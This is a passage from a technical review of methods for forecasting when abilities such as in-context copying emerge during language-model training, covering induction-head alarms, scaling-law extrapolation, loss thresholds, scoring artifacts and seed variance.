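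This coefficient is the only one of these signals that has a general definition and that researchers have tracked through a language model's training without choosing a skill in advance. But Hoogland and colleagues used it to describe training runs, not to predict changes in them. A turning point in a noisy curve becomes clear only after the curve has turned, so a boundary drawn using the full curve may fall earlier than any alarm could. Scoring the coefficient as a forecast would require an alarm rule that uses only earlier checkpoints. The theory behind it also describes minima, which a network in the middle of training hasn't reached, so experiments have to establish whether the coefficient is useful as an early warning.

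### Splitting the loss by example and direction

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) grouped examples whose losses fall at similar times to find sudden improvements that the average loss hides. Separate loss curves for each example aren't always enough, because one token can depend on several skills. For instance, getting the tens digit of 357 + 268 right requires adding 5 and 6 and carrying a 1 from the units.

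Their method, POLCA, therefore also splits each change in loss by the direction in which the weights moved. For an example x and a direction b, the contribution of one interval of training is approximately

⟨b, ∇ℓ(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩,

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is how quickly the loss on x changes in direction b, and the second is how far the weights moved that way. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curved most strongly, added up the contributions over training and grouped examples with similar curves.

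One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter Transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases with a carry. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% when POLCA was used. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found groups defined by grammar, such as predictions of "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Some pairs of groups also moved in opposite directions, so improvement on one partly canceled a decline on the other in the average.

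The timing of these breakthroughs is less certain than the groups. The method picks the point of greatest acceleration on each curve, so it returns a time even if the curve contains only random fluctuations. Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough hidden if it comes after step 1,000, when the average loss has leveled off, and 36% of POLCA's groups had one. Since 90% of the run comes after that step, random fluctuations could also produce late times. But grouping by ordinary loss curves produced no hidden breakthroughs, and the near-perfect separation of carries is hard to attribute to noise.

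POLCA cannot yet give a warning because it needs the finished run. It discards directions along which the average loss was higher at the end of training than at the start, and it searches the whole run for the greatest acceleration. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not measure lead times or false alarms. Their arithmetic experiment also recorded losses every 20 steps, while Pythia's checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart. The method may be more useful for choosing what to forecast. A developer could use a group of examples found in one run as a separate test in the next, and track its loss from the start.

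## Forecasting when in-context copying appears

The most thorough test of an internal warning signal concerns in-context copying, a model's ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and reaches "Mrs" again, the model predicts "Dursley". Researchers know which part of the circuit behind this ability has to work first, so they can watch that part during training.

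### Two attention heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, attribute this copying to pairs of attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key at every earlier position, and copies information from the positions where the two match best. Copying "Dursley" takes one head in an earlier layer and one in a later layer:

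1. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and passes on which token is there. The position of "Dursley" then carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. The induction head, at the second "Mrs", looks for a position that follows an earlier "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token.

The induction head depends on the previous-token head. Without it, the position of "Dursley" would contain no information about the "Mrs" before it. The second "Mrs" could then only match the first "Mrs", and copying that token would produce "Mrs Mrs". Heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output, so the circuit needs at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models never developed induction heads.

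They then changed the architecture so that each key included part of the key before it:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁,

where α is a number that the model learns and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. This gives every head access to the preceding token without a separate previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did learn to use earlier context, and two-layer models learned it sooner than ordinary ones. The need to build a previous-token head therefore seems to be part of what delays copying.

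Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 uses a different circuit. The earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes their positions to the induction head, which attends to the position after each copy. A developer who monitored only previous-token heads could miss this kind of copying.

Researchers detect induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Because the sequence is random, knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help the model predict it.

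Across 34 models, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly, usually between 1 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using context. The loss on the 500th token of a text went from less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th to about 0.4 below it. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this gain. For large models, the evidence is only correlational. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the process to a small model described by 19 numbers. Three of these numbers make up an induction circuit, and the loss dropped as they grew, even when the researchers disabled the rest.

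Olsson and colleagues estimate that large models start copying from context 1% to 2% of the way through training. That is too early for copying to be an example of the late abilities that worry developers, but it is still a useful test case for forecasting.

### A date from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predict when induction heads form before training begins. Their formula uses only the batch size B, which is the number of sequences per step, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens per sequence:

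U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

U is the step at which the prefix-matching score starts to rise. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, and the measured average over three seeds was about 3,200. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23%, but each step then covers twice as much text, so the model needs 55% more tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this was on the same models used for the fit. When they held out a fifth of the models at a time, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of steps. Model size made no detectable difference (p = 0.97). If that holds more widely, a developer could estimate when in-context copying will appear in a large model by training a very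 small one with the same batch and context sizes.

A high correlation across such different settings still allows sizable errors for a single model. For Pythia's batch and context sizes, the formula predicts that induction heads form at about step 400. When Howe later examined five Pythia models, the heads were still missing at step 512 and fully present at the next checkpoint, step 1,000, so they formed at least a quarter later than predicted. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which Aoyama and colleagues kept the same in all the models they trained themselves. Howe found that changing the learning rate changes when the heads form.

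The formula cannot predict whether induction heads will form. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never developed them, and Aoyama and colleagues excluded these models from the fit. For a batch size of 16 and a context of 16 tokens, the formula predicts induction heads at about step 37,000, but the model had developed none after about 3.9 million steps.

A second rule, based on the training text, addresses this. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied two properties. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability, P_B, is how often such a token has the same successor as before. Induction heads formed when reliability was above roughly

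P_B = 0.156 · P_A^(−0.378).

For a model to learn to copy, reliability must be about 37% if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% if only 1% are. Researchers can use this boundary to design training text on which a model will never learn to copy.

A formula based on the amount of text per step may work because no particular piece of text triggers the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) supports this explanation. The training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, although the heads appeared suddenly. The heads kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window where the heads normally emerge.

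Because the formula contains only training settings, it gives the same date for every seed. In the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three seeds, the standard deviation of the date ranged from 2% to 16%. Predicting how a particular run will differ requires measurements from that run.

### Thirty runs with different seeds

Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers that differed only in their seed. The training text was an artificial language in which each token sets the odds for the next, and some passages repeat at varying distances. Howe counted a model as able to copy once its advantage on repeated random sequences reached 2 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) in two consecutive evaluations. An advantage of 2 nats makes the correct tokens about seven times as probable. The models met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

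The alarm was the first step at which a previous-token head in the first layer scored at least 0.10. This internal signal had tied with a training-loss rule in ranking the runs, at 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before the event, and the median lead of 975 steps was about 15% of the time to the event. The loss rule had a median lead of only 50 steps and fired 25 steps too late in at least one run, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight to make it as strong as possible. Watching the behavior alone would not have helped, because the small improvements in copying before the jump had almost no correlation with its timing (−0.03).

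Howe then used the alarm to forecast when the event would occur. Howe measured how much the delay between alarm and event varied in half of the runs, and used this to set a range of about 300 steps for each run in the other half. All 15 events fell inside their ranges. Without the alarm, a forecaster who knew the results of earlier runs could only have narrowed the event to a span of 1,750 steps. For this one configuration, the alarm reduces the range to about a sixth of that span.

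Before testing the rule on new configurations, Howe fixed its prediction that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The first blind test used a wider model and text with less repetition, and the second used a different artificial language. Copying appeared within the predicted window in 10 of 10 cases in the first test and 9 of 10 in the second. The median time from alarm to copying was 1,012 steps in the first test and 988 in the second.

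### From a fixed delay to a ratio

The fixed delay failed when Howe changed how fast the models learn. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The original rule would have predicted copying more than 1,000 steps too early. The blind tests had not revealed this problem because neither change made in them had much effect on the overall pace of learning.

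The ratio between the two times was more stable. Across 80 runs, whose dates differed by up to a factor of three, the alarm came after a median of 84% of the time to the event. The lowest figure was 74% and the highest 90%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a range:

1.11 · t_alarm ≤ t_event ≤ 1.36 · t_alarm.

Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a separate test. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, the range covered all five events. This is still weak evidence, because a rule that covers only 55% of events on average would cover all five about one time in twenty.

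| Test | What was new | Predicted range | Events inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the 30 runs | Seed | About 300 steps wide | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Model width, amount of repetition | Alarm + 825 to 1,125 steps | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | Language | Alarm + 825 to 1,125 steps | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | Learning rate | Alarm × 1.11 to 1.36 | 5 of 5 |

The ratio rule applies to more configurations but gives much less precise predictions. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the event should follow between steps 5,550 and 6,800, a range of 1,250 steps. Across seeds in the original 30 runs, the event came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps. The ratio rule's range is therefore 71% as wide as the one a forecaster could give without looking inside the model.

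This comparison favors the forecaster who already has 30 finished runs with the same settings. When the settings are new, nobody knows that spread, and the ratio rule at least gives the time scale. The range may also be wider than necessary, since it covers the extremes of all 80 runs. In the third blind test, the event came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm time. For an alarm at step 5,000, that would be steps 5,800 to 6,130. Howe has not tested a range that narrow on new settings.

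### A language built to cause false alarms

In addition to the original 30 runs, Howe trained 15 models that could not learn to copy, 10 because their training text contained no repetition and 5 because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of these 15 runs, and it gave no false positives in the three blind tests.

Howe was surprised that previous-token heads did not form on the text without repetition. A token's odds in this language depend only on the token before it, which the model already has at its current position, so looking one position further back helps only where text repeats. The blocked runs therefore had neither a previous-token head nor an induction head, which made them an easy test for the alarm.

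Howe then built a language in which the two preceding tokens together affect the next one. A previous-token head is useful in this language whether or not anything repeats. In 10 blocked runs on it, the alarm fired every time, between steps 650 and 4,400, but copying never followed.

Howe repaired the alarm by also requiring a small early improvement in copying itself at the same evaluation. This second sign was also unreliable alone, firing too early in 2 of the 10 runs that learned to copy. The combined alarm never fired in the 10 blocked runs on the new, harder language or in the 10 on the original language. In the runs that learned to copy, it ranked the dates perfectly and had a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe specified the combination before seeing the results, which makes it more convincing than a repair chosen afterward. But with only 10 blocked runs on the new language, the true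 false-alarm rate there could still be as high as 26%.

Ordinary text resembles the harder language because a previous-token head is useful even when nothing repeats. For example, the probability of "Times" after "York" depends on whether "New" came before "York". In a real language model, the appearance of a previous-token head would therefore probably be just as unreliable, on its own, as a sign that copying will follow.

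### Forecasters that failed on grokking

Howe developed these scoring rules on 466 runs of grokking, the delayed jump from memorized answers to a general solution. The runs used modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe changed the training procedure, which shifted the timing of the jump by up to a factor of about 100.

Forecasting worked when conditions were unchanged. On the image task, a forecaster that combined several internal signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalization. It raised no false alarms in networks that had settled into the wrong solution. On new runs, its median lead was 18,000 steps.

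A forecaster based only on the overall size of the weights had a median lead of zero in the runs with altered training, because Howe had held the weights at sizes where ordinary networks never generalize. The combined forecaster also failed, because it had learned to use weight size to rule out false alarms, and weight size was misleading in these runs. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms.

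Howe combined that probe with a range of workable weight sizes taken from earlier experiments, not fitted to the new data. This restored a lead of 12,400 steps with no misses. Knowledge of how the network learns thus carried over to the new conditions, while the fitted thresholds did not. Thresholds fitted on arithmetic also failed on images, and vice versa.

On the arithmetic task, no forecaster kept false alarms at or below 5%. Some blocked networks had built all the structure of a general solution but never generalized, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks before their jump. One eigenvalue-based signal that needed no labeled data initially gave a lead of 34,200 steps. It raised false alarms on new runs, and Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the changes to the training procedure. Yang's ratio also comes from eigenvalues and needs no labels, so it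 should be tested in the same way.

### Public checkpoints

Howe looked for the same sequence in models trained on real text. At step 512 in the Pythia models, a previous-token head scored 0.37, about ten times the starting level, but the best induction head scored only 0.019 and there was almost no copying. By step 1,000, the induction score was 0.93 and the copying advantage was 9.7 nats.

The OLMo models gave similar results. After 8 billion tokens, the first-generation model had a previous-token score of 0.43, but its copying advantage was still below the 2-nat threshold, which it passed by 12 billion. OLMo 2 had a score of 0.22 at 1 billion tokens and showed no copying. It could copy by its next checkpoint, 20 billion tokens later. Copying did not come first in any of the seven series of checkpoints.

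This is evidence that the order is the same in real language models, but it doesn't test the forecast. None of these models was blocked from learning to copy, and Howe used the single alarm that had failed on the harder language. The checkpoints are also too far apart to compare seeds. In the 30 small runs, the latest date was 1.31 times the earliest, while Pythia's step 1,000 is almost twice step 512. If Pythia's seeds varied as much as the small runs, most or all of them could learn to copy between the same two checkpoints.

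The order also depends on how researchers count heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines three models with about a billion parameters each, and dates previous-token attention to the point at which 30 heads pass a strict threshold. By this measure, previous-token and induction heads appear at the same checkpoint in Pythia, at about 6 billion tokens. In OLMo, induction heads appear at 23 billion tokens and previous-token heads only at 117 billion. Induction heads could still rely on previous-token heads, because an induction head may need only one and the other 29 can form later. But a developer who used this strict count to predict induction heads in OLMo would have received the warning long after they appeared.

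### Requirements for other abilities

Howe's procedure for a developer who wants to forecast some other ability has five steps:

1. Identify an internal component that the ability depends on and that forms earlier.
2. Combine a measure of that component with an early, partial sign of the behavior, and record both often during training.
3. Train blocked models, including some in which the component is useful for another reason.
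4. Use a group of runs with different seeds to measure the ratio between alarm and event.
5. Fix the rule before monitoring the real run, and test it again after any change that could affect the pace of learning.

The first step is the hardest. Induction heads have a known precursor because researchers had already worked out the circuit in small models, but Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have none. The third and fourth steps require many training runs. Howe trained 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card, but because of the number of runs, a frontier developer would have to measure the ratio on small models and assume it holds for the large one.

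The evidence for that assumption is thin so far. All the scored forecasts of copying come from one author and concern one ability in models with at most two layers, trained on artificial languages. The spread between seeds, which the forecasts are meant to explain, exceeded Howe's minimum of 1.3 by just 0.01. Howe published the predictions in advance, but in a repository under Howe's control, not with an independent registry. Howe also reports many failed predictions, including two tests in which the main rule failed, which makes selective reporting less likely. An independent group could repeat the main experiment cheaply, and this would strengthen the evidence more than further tests by Howe.

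Even a reliable ratio would give little warning of copying. If a model learns to copy 1% to 2% of the way through a 47-day run like Olmo 3's, an alarm 84% of the way to that point leaves two to four hours. For an ability that appears halfway through the run, the same ratio would leave almost four days, enough to pause training and examine the model. But Howe has measured the ratio only for copying and doesn't know why it is close to 84%, so it could be quite different for an ability that appears that late.

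## Extrapolating task scores from early checkpoints

When an ability has no known precursor, a developer can still extend the curves of loss and test scores from earlier checkpoints. This works fairly well for the loss. Test scores are harder to predict because many stay at chance for much of a run, and a flat curve doesn't show when the score will start to rise.

### Extrapolating the loss

The usual formula relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text:

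L = c + a/P^α + b/D^β,

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the forecaster fits the other five numbers to measured losses. Within a single run P doesn't change, so the first two terms merge into one constant and only the last term falls.

Suppose the constant is 1.9, b is 2 and β is 0.3, with D in billions of tokens (all numbers are invented). The loss is then 2.40 after 100 billion tokens, 2.26 after 300 billion and 2.15 after 1,000 billion. A developer at 300 billion tokens would fit the curve to the losses so far and use it to predict the loss at the end of training.

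*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected losses from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. When predicting the largest model in a family from the smaller ones, the best error was typically about 4%. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the others gave an average error of 18%. Including checkpoints from throughout training, except the very early ones, improved the fits. For Pythia and some other families, leaving out checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

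They also found that a developer can usually estimate a model's final loss from about the first third of its own run. An error of 4% would be poor for such an estimate. In the invented run, the loss falls by only 5% between 300 and 1,000 billion tokens, so predicting no further drop would be nearly as accurate. In one experiment that Choshen and colleagues cite, doubling the training text lowered the loss by about 4%. Forecasts within a run should have errors below 4%, because a model shares its seed with its own checkpoints, and a different seed alone can change the loss by up to 3.5%.

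The formula has no term for the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually lower it during training, often along a cosine curve that reaches its minimum at the last planned token. Large updates keep the weights from settling, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has a higher loss than a finished model trained on the same amount of text. A curve fitted to such checkpoints can therefore overestimate the final loss. The error may be larger if the developer holds the learning rate steady and lowers it only near the end, because earlier checkpoints don't show the drop in loss that follows.

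For this reason, many researchers have trained a separate model for each amount of text. Choshen and colleagues instead treat the effect as negligible. Their fits suggest that it often is, but they suspect it may explain why the earliest checkpoints fit badly. They leave a formula that includes the learning rate to future work. Published forecasts are also hard to compare because only 29 of the 51 papers on such curves surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) report how they used intermediate checkpoints.

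### Abilities that appear at a certain loss

Forecasting the loss helps predict abilities only if loss and abilities are linked. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) replaces size with loss in this definition.

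In "Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective", Du et al. (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They tested a checkpoint on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model late in training scored about the same as a large model early in training if their losses were equal.

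On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam test called C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four are closer to two independent cases than four, because the two math tests contain the same problems and the two exam tests are similar in kind. That makes the shared threshold less surprising than Du and colleagues found it.

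In principle, a developer could find the threshold with a small model trained for a long time, then use the extrapolated loss to predict when a larger model will cross it. In the invented run, the loss falls below the threshold of 2.2 at about 560 billion tokens, a little over halfway through training. But if the developer's forecast of the final loss were 4% too high, at 2.24, the developer would conclude that the ability won't appear in this run at all. The loss curve is so flat late in training that a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted crossing time.

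The threshold also has to come from comparable models, since Du and colleagues caution that losses aren't directly comparable across different training texts or tokenizers. Small models can be used to find the threshold only if they can reach that loss, so this method doesn't help with abilities that only the largest models acquire. Even on the same data, loss doesn't fully predict ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that some small Pythia models never learn a simple repetition task that other models of the same size, trained with different seeds, do learn.

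In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) found loss thresholds in a much simpler setting. They trained four sizes of small Transformer on interrupted number sequences, each with its own hidden rule. When a sequence resumes, a label identifies it. The model has to recall which sequence the label stands for to predict the first value after it, but can predict the second by recognizing the sequence from the first value.

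The larger models learned both skills after fewer examples, but the loss at which each skill appeared was nearly the same for all sizes. The models began to predict the first value successfully at a loss of about 0.065, and the second at slightly above 0.1. In one version of the task, however, the smallest model learned to predict the first value at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did.

Daniels and colleagues also tracked how well OLMo 2 7B translated between Spanish and English over a single training run. The prompt contained two example translations labeled only "X" and "Y". The model's accuracy on the first token of the new translation jumped around step 50,000, while its accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. With the labels "Spanish" and "English", the gap between the two accuracies disappeared. The model could evidently translate before the jump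 but couldn't infer the task from the examples. A developer who tested only one kind of prompt could therefore be far off about when the model learned to translate.

### How scoring can create a jump

Some jumps in task scores come from the way researchers score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that abilities seem to emerge suddenly under all-or-nothing scores, while finer scores for the same models improve smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰. The table shows the result for six invented checkpoints.

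| Checkpoint | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 90.4% |

The share of correct tokens rises steadily, but on a test with 100 questions the first two checkpoints would most likely score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence came from models of different sizes. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy in the GPT-3 family rose sharply with size on problems with long answers, while the number of token edits needed to correct the answers fell smoothly. The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one run.

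A developer at checkpoint 3 could extrapolate token accuracy to 90% at checkpoint 5 and predict that about 35% of whole answers will be right. Small errors in token accuracy change this forecast substantially, since 87% gives 25% and 93% gives 48%. The forecast also assumes that all tokens are equally hard. If nine tokens are always right and the tenth, which perhaps depends on a carried digit, is right 10% of the time, the average token accuracy is 91%. The formula then predicts that 39% of answers will be correct, but only 10% are.

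The survey objects that finer scores can reward answers that are badly wrong. The answer 2724 to the sum 4237 + 5487 differs from the correct 9724 by one token edit but is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance as a measure of arithmetic ability. It matters less for forecasting, where a finer score is useful if it predicts the later exact score.

Jumps that persist under finer scores are a bigger problem for Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. Answers to multiple-choice questions are usually a single token, so the need to get several tokens right can't explain a jump on MMLU. Du and colleagues measured the probability their models gave to the correct option, which stayed at chance too until the loss fell to about 2.2. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1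 for the right option, 0 for the others). This score improved before the threshold. But a model that gives all four options equal probability scores 0.75, while one that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, so a fall toward 0.75 shows only that the model is becoming less overconfident.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested models that differ only in their random seed on addition problems longer than those in training. It scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous counterpart of exact matching that also catches the carried-digit problem. The models still fell into separate clusters, which would not happen if the jumps were only an artifact of scoring. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains only some jumps, and developers have to check each task separately.

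### Counting rare successes

A developer can also keep the all-or-nothing score and measure it more precisely. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) do this with PassUntil, which samples a very large number of answers from a model and uses the share that are correct to estimate its success rate, however small. They report that small models improve consistently on tasks where ordinary tests register almost nothing.

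Suppose three checkpoints, each trained on twice as much text as the one before, have success rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% on a task. All three would probably score zero on an ordinary test, but repeated sampling would show the success rate rising tenfold with each doubling. Extending the trend gives 1% after the next doubling and 10% after the one after that. Hu and colleagues studied how performance changes with model size, but the same method works for checkpoints of a single run.

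Very low success rates take many attempts to measure. At a rate of 0.001%, a model needs about a million attempts to succeed ten times. The developer also needs an automatic way to check answers and has to rule out lucky guesses. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training examples is right 2.6% of the time, so a 1% success rate is no evidence that a model can do the math. On a test with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, which hides any rare real successes.

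### Finetuning models that still fail

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, start from models that still score at chance and train them further on examples of the task. After this finetuning, models begin to beat chance at a higher loss, which means earlier in pretraining, than models that only get a few examples in the prompt. More finetuning data moves this point earlier still. Snell and colleagues use the pattern to predict when models will manage without finetuning:

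1. Take evenly spaced checkpoints from one pretraining run and finetune copies of each on different amounts of data.
2. Fit the scores with a line that is flat at first and then rises: score = B + A · max(E(n) − L, 0). Here L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope, and E(n) is the loss at which models finetuned on n examples start to improve.
3. At the same time, fit how that point moves with the amount of data: E(n) = C + k · (log n)^α.
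4. Set n to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. E(n) is then the predicted loss at which the ability will appear without finetuning.

To use invented numbers again, suppose models finetuned on 5,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.45, and models finetuned on 500 start at 2.35. If α is 1, each tenfold reduction in data lowers this threshold by 0.1. An ordinary prompt with five examples is two more tenfold reductions away, so the predicted threshold for prompting is 2.15. A developer could make this forecast when their model's loss is 2.3 and it still scores at chance when prompted.

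The experiments used OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). Snell and colleagues based their forecasts only on checkpoints of the 3B run, which stayed at or near chance on all four tests. They then used checkpoints of all three models to find where scores actually began to rise above chance. The forecasts therefore use checkpoints from one run to predict a change that happens in larger models.

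With all the 3B checkpoints, every prediction came within 0.1 nats of the actual loss, which was their criterion for success. To test how early the method works, they withheld the later checkpoints and compared the compute used for the earliest successful prediction with the compute used to train the first larger-model checkpoint that had the ability.

| Test | Lead in compute | Compute used, as a share of what the ability took |
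|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 23% |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 26% |
| CoLA | 2.3 times | 43% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 53% |

Snell and colleagues didn't test whether the same leads hold within one run. If the leads did hold, and an ability appeared halfway through a 47-day run, a developer could forecast it about 18 days ahead for a task like MMLU and 11 days ahead for one like CommonsenseQA. Howe's ratio for copying would give less than four days' warning.

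These leads are less impressive given how much error the criterion allows. In the invented run from the start of this section, the loss passes 2.2 at about 560 billion tokens. A forecast of 2.3 or 2.1 would count as a success, but the run reaches 2.3 at about 210 billion tokens and 2.1 at about 2,150 billion. The tolerance covers a tenfold range of training, which is wider than the longest lead in the table. Snell and colleagues report that many of their errors were much smaller than 0.1. A developer who needs to know when a behavior will appear would want those errors converted to tokens for the run in question.

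They also measured the method's lead from the earliest forecast that turned out to be right. On GSM8K, a forecast that used more checkpoints than the earliest successful one narrowly failed, and a developer wouldn't know at the time which forecasts to trust. All four abilities eventually appeared in the larger models, so the tests can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

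Snell and colleagues tried the method on a harder case, the APPS programming problems, of which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16%. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters (range about 250 to 500 billion), but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this. The loss at the predicted starting point differs from the 70B model's by only about 0.15 nats, so a small difference in loss can matter a great deal.

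It isn't clear why finetuning moves the starting point. It may bring out an ability the model already partly has, or speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later. Snell and colleagues caution that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent. Their method also extrapolates only about fourfold, far less than the thousandfold OpenAI reported for GPT-4, although OpenAI forecast abilities that smaller models already had to some degree.

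### How often scores follow a predictable curve

Once a model scores above chance, a developer can try to extend its score directly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often that is possible. They reanalyzed 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In the favorable case, the score follows

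y = a · exp(c · x) + b,

where x is the model's loss on a validation text and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve or showed no trend at all.

The choice of validation text also mattered. Models trained on two different collections had the same curve on HellaSwag when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but one collection looked clearly better when loss was measured on code. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the validation text reversed which collection did better.

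Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that also appeared in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, using 200 checkpoints from models with up to 1 billion parameters. The two studies gave different trends on three of the ten. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first study, which offered fewer answer choices, and followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses were too similar. Some of the 46 tasks may look irregular for the same reason. When every model is still above the threshold loss for a task, its scores appear to have no trend, and only better models could reveal one.

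The 39% therefore describes a particular set of models and tests, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) repeats the figure and concludes that carefully chosen scores reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. It also cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to ability across model sizes, architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. This agrees with Du and colleagues, who kept their data fixed and found a single curve for each benchmark, although four of their 12 curves had a sharp bend.

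Forecasting within one run avoids several of these difficulties, because the developer can keep the validation text, the prompts and the number of answer choices the same for every checkpoint. Scores can still follow irregular curves, as with Amber's MMLU score, which fell before it rose. Developers may also switch to a more selective mix of text for midtraining, near the end of the run and after they have made the forecast from early checkpoints. This matters because the link between loss and ability seems to depend on the training data.

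## Random seeds, recipe changes and abilities that are later lost

An accurate early measurement can still give a wrong forecast of the finished model. A model trained with the same recipe but a different random seed may acquire an ability at a different time or not at all. Developers also tend to change the recipe near the end of pretraining, and models sometimes lose abilities they had earlier.

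### Fifty Pythia runs

The seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. To measure how much the seed matters, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained nine more runs of each of five small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. With the original runs, this gives ten seeds per size.

Benchmark scores hardly depended on the seed. On four benchmarks where models of every size did better than chance, only 2 of the 50 finished models were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs whose loss spiked during training. With only ten runs at that size, the true rate of such instability could be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

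Individual answers varied much more, so two models with the same score can get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. From about step 10,000 to the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, two models with this κ choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

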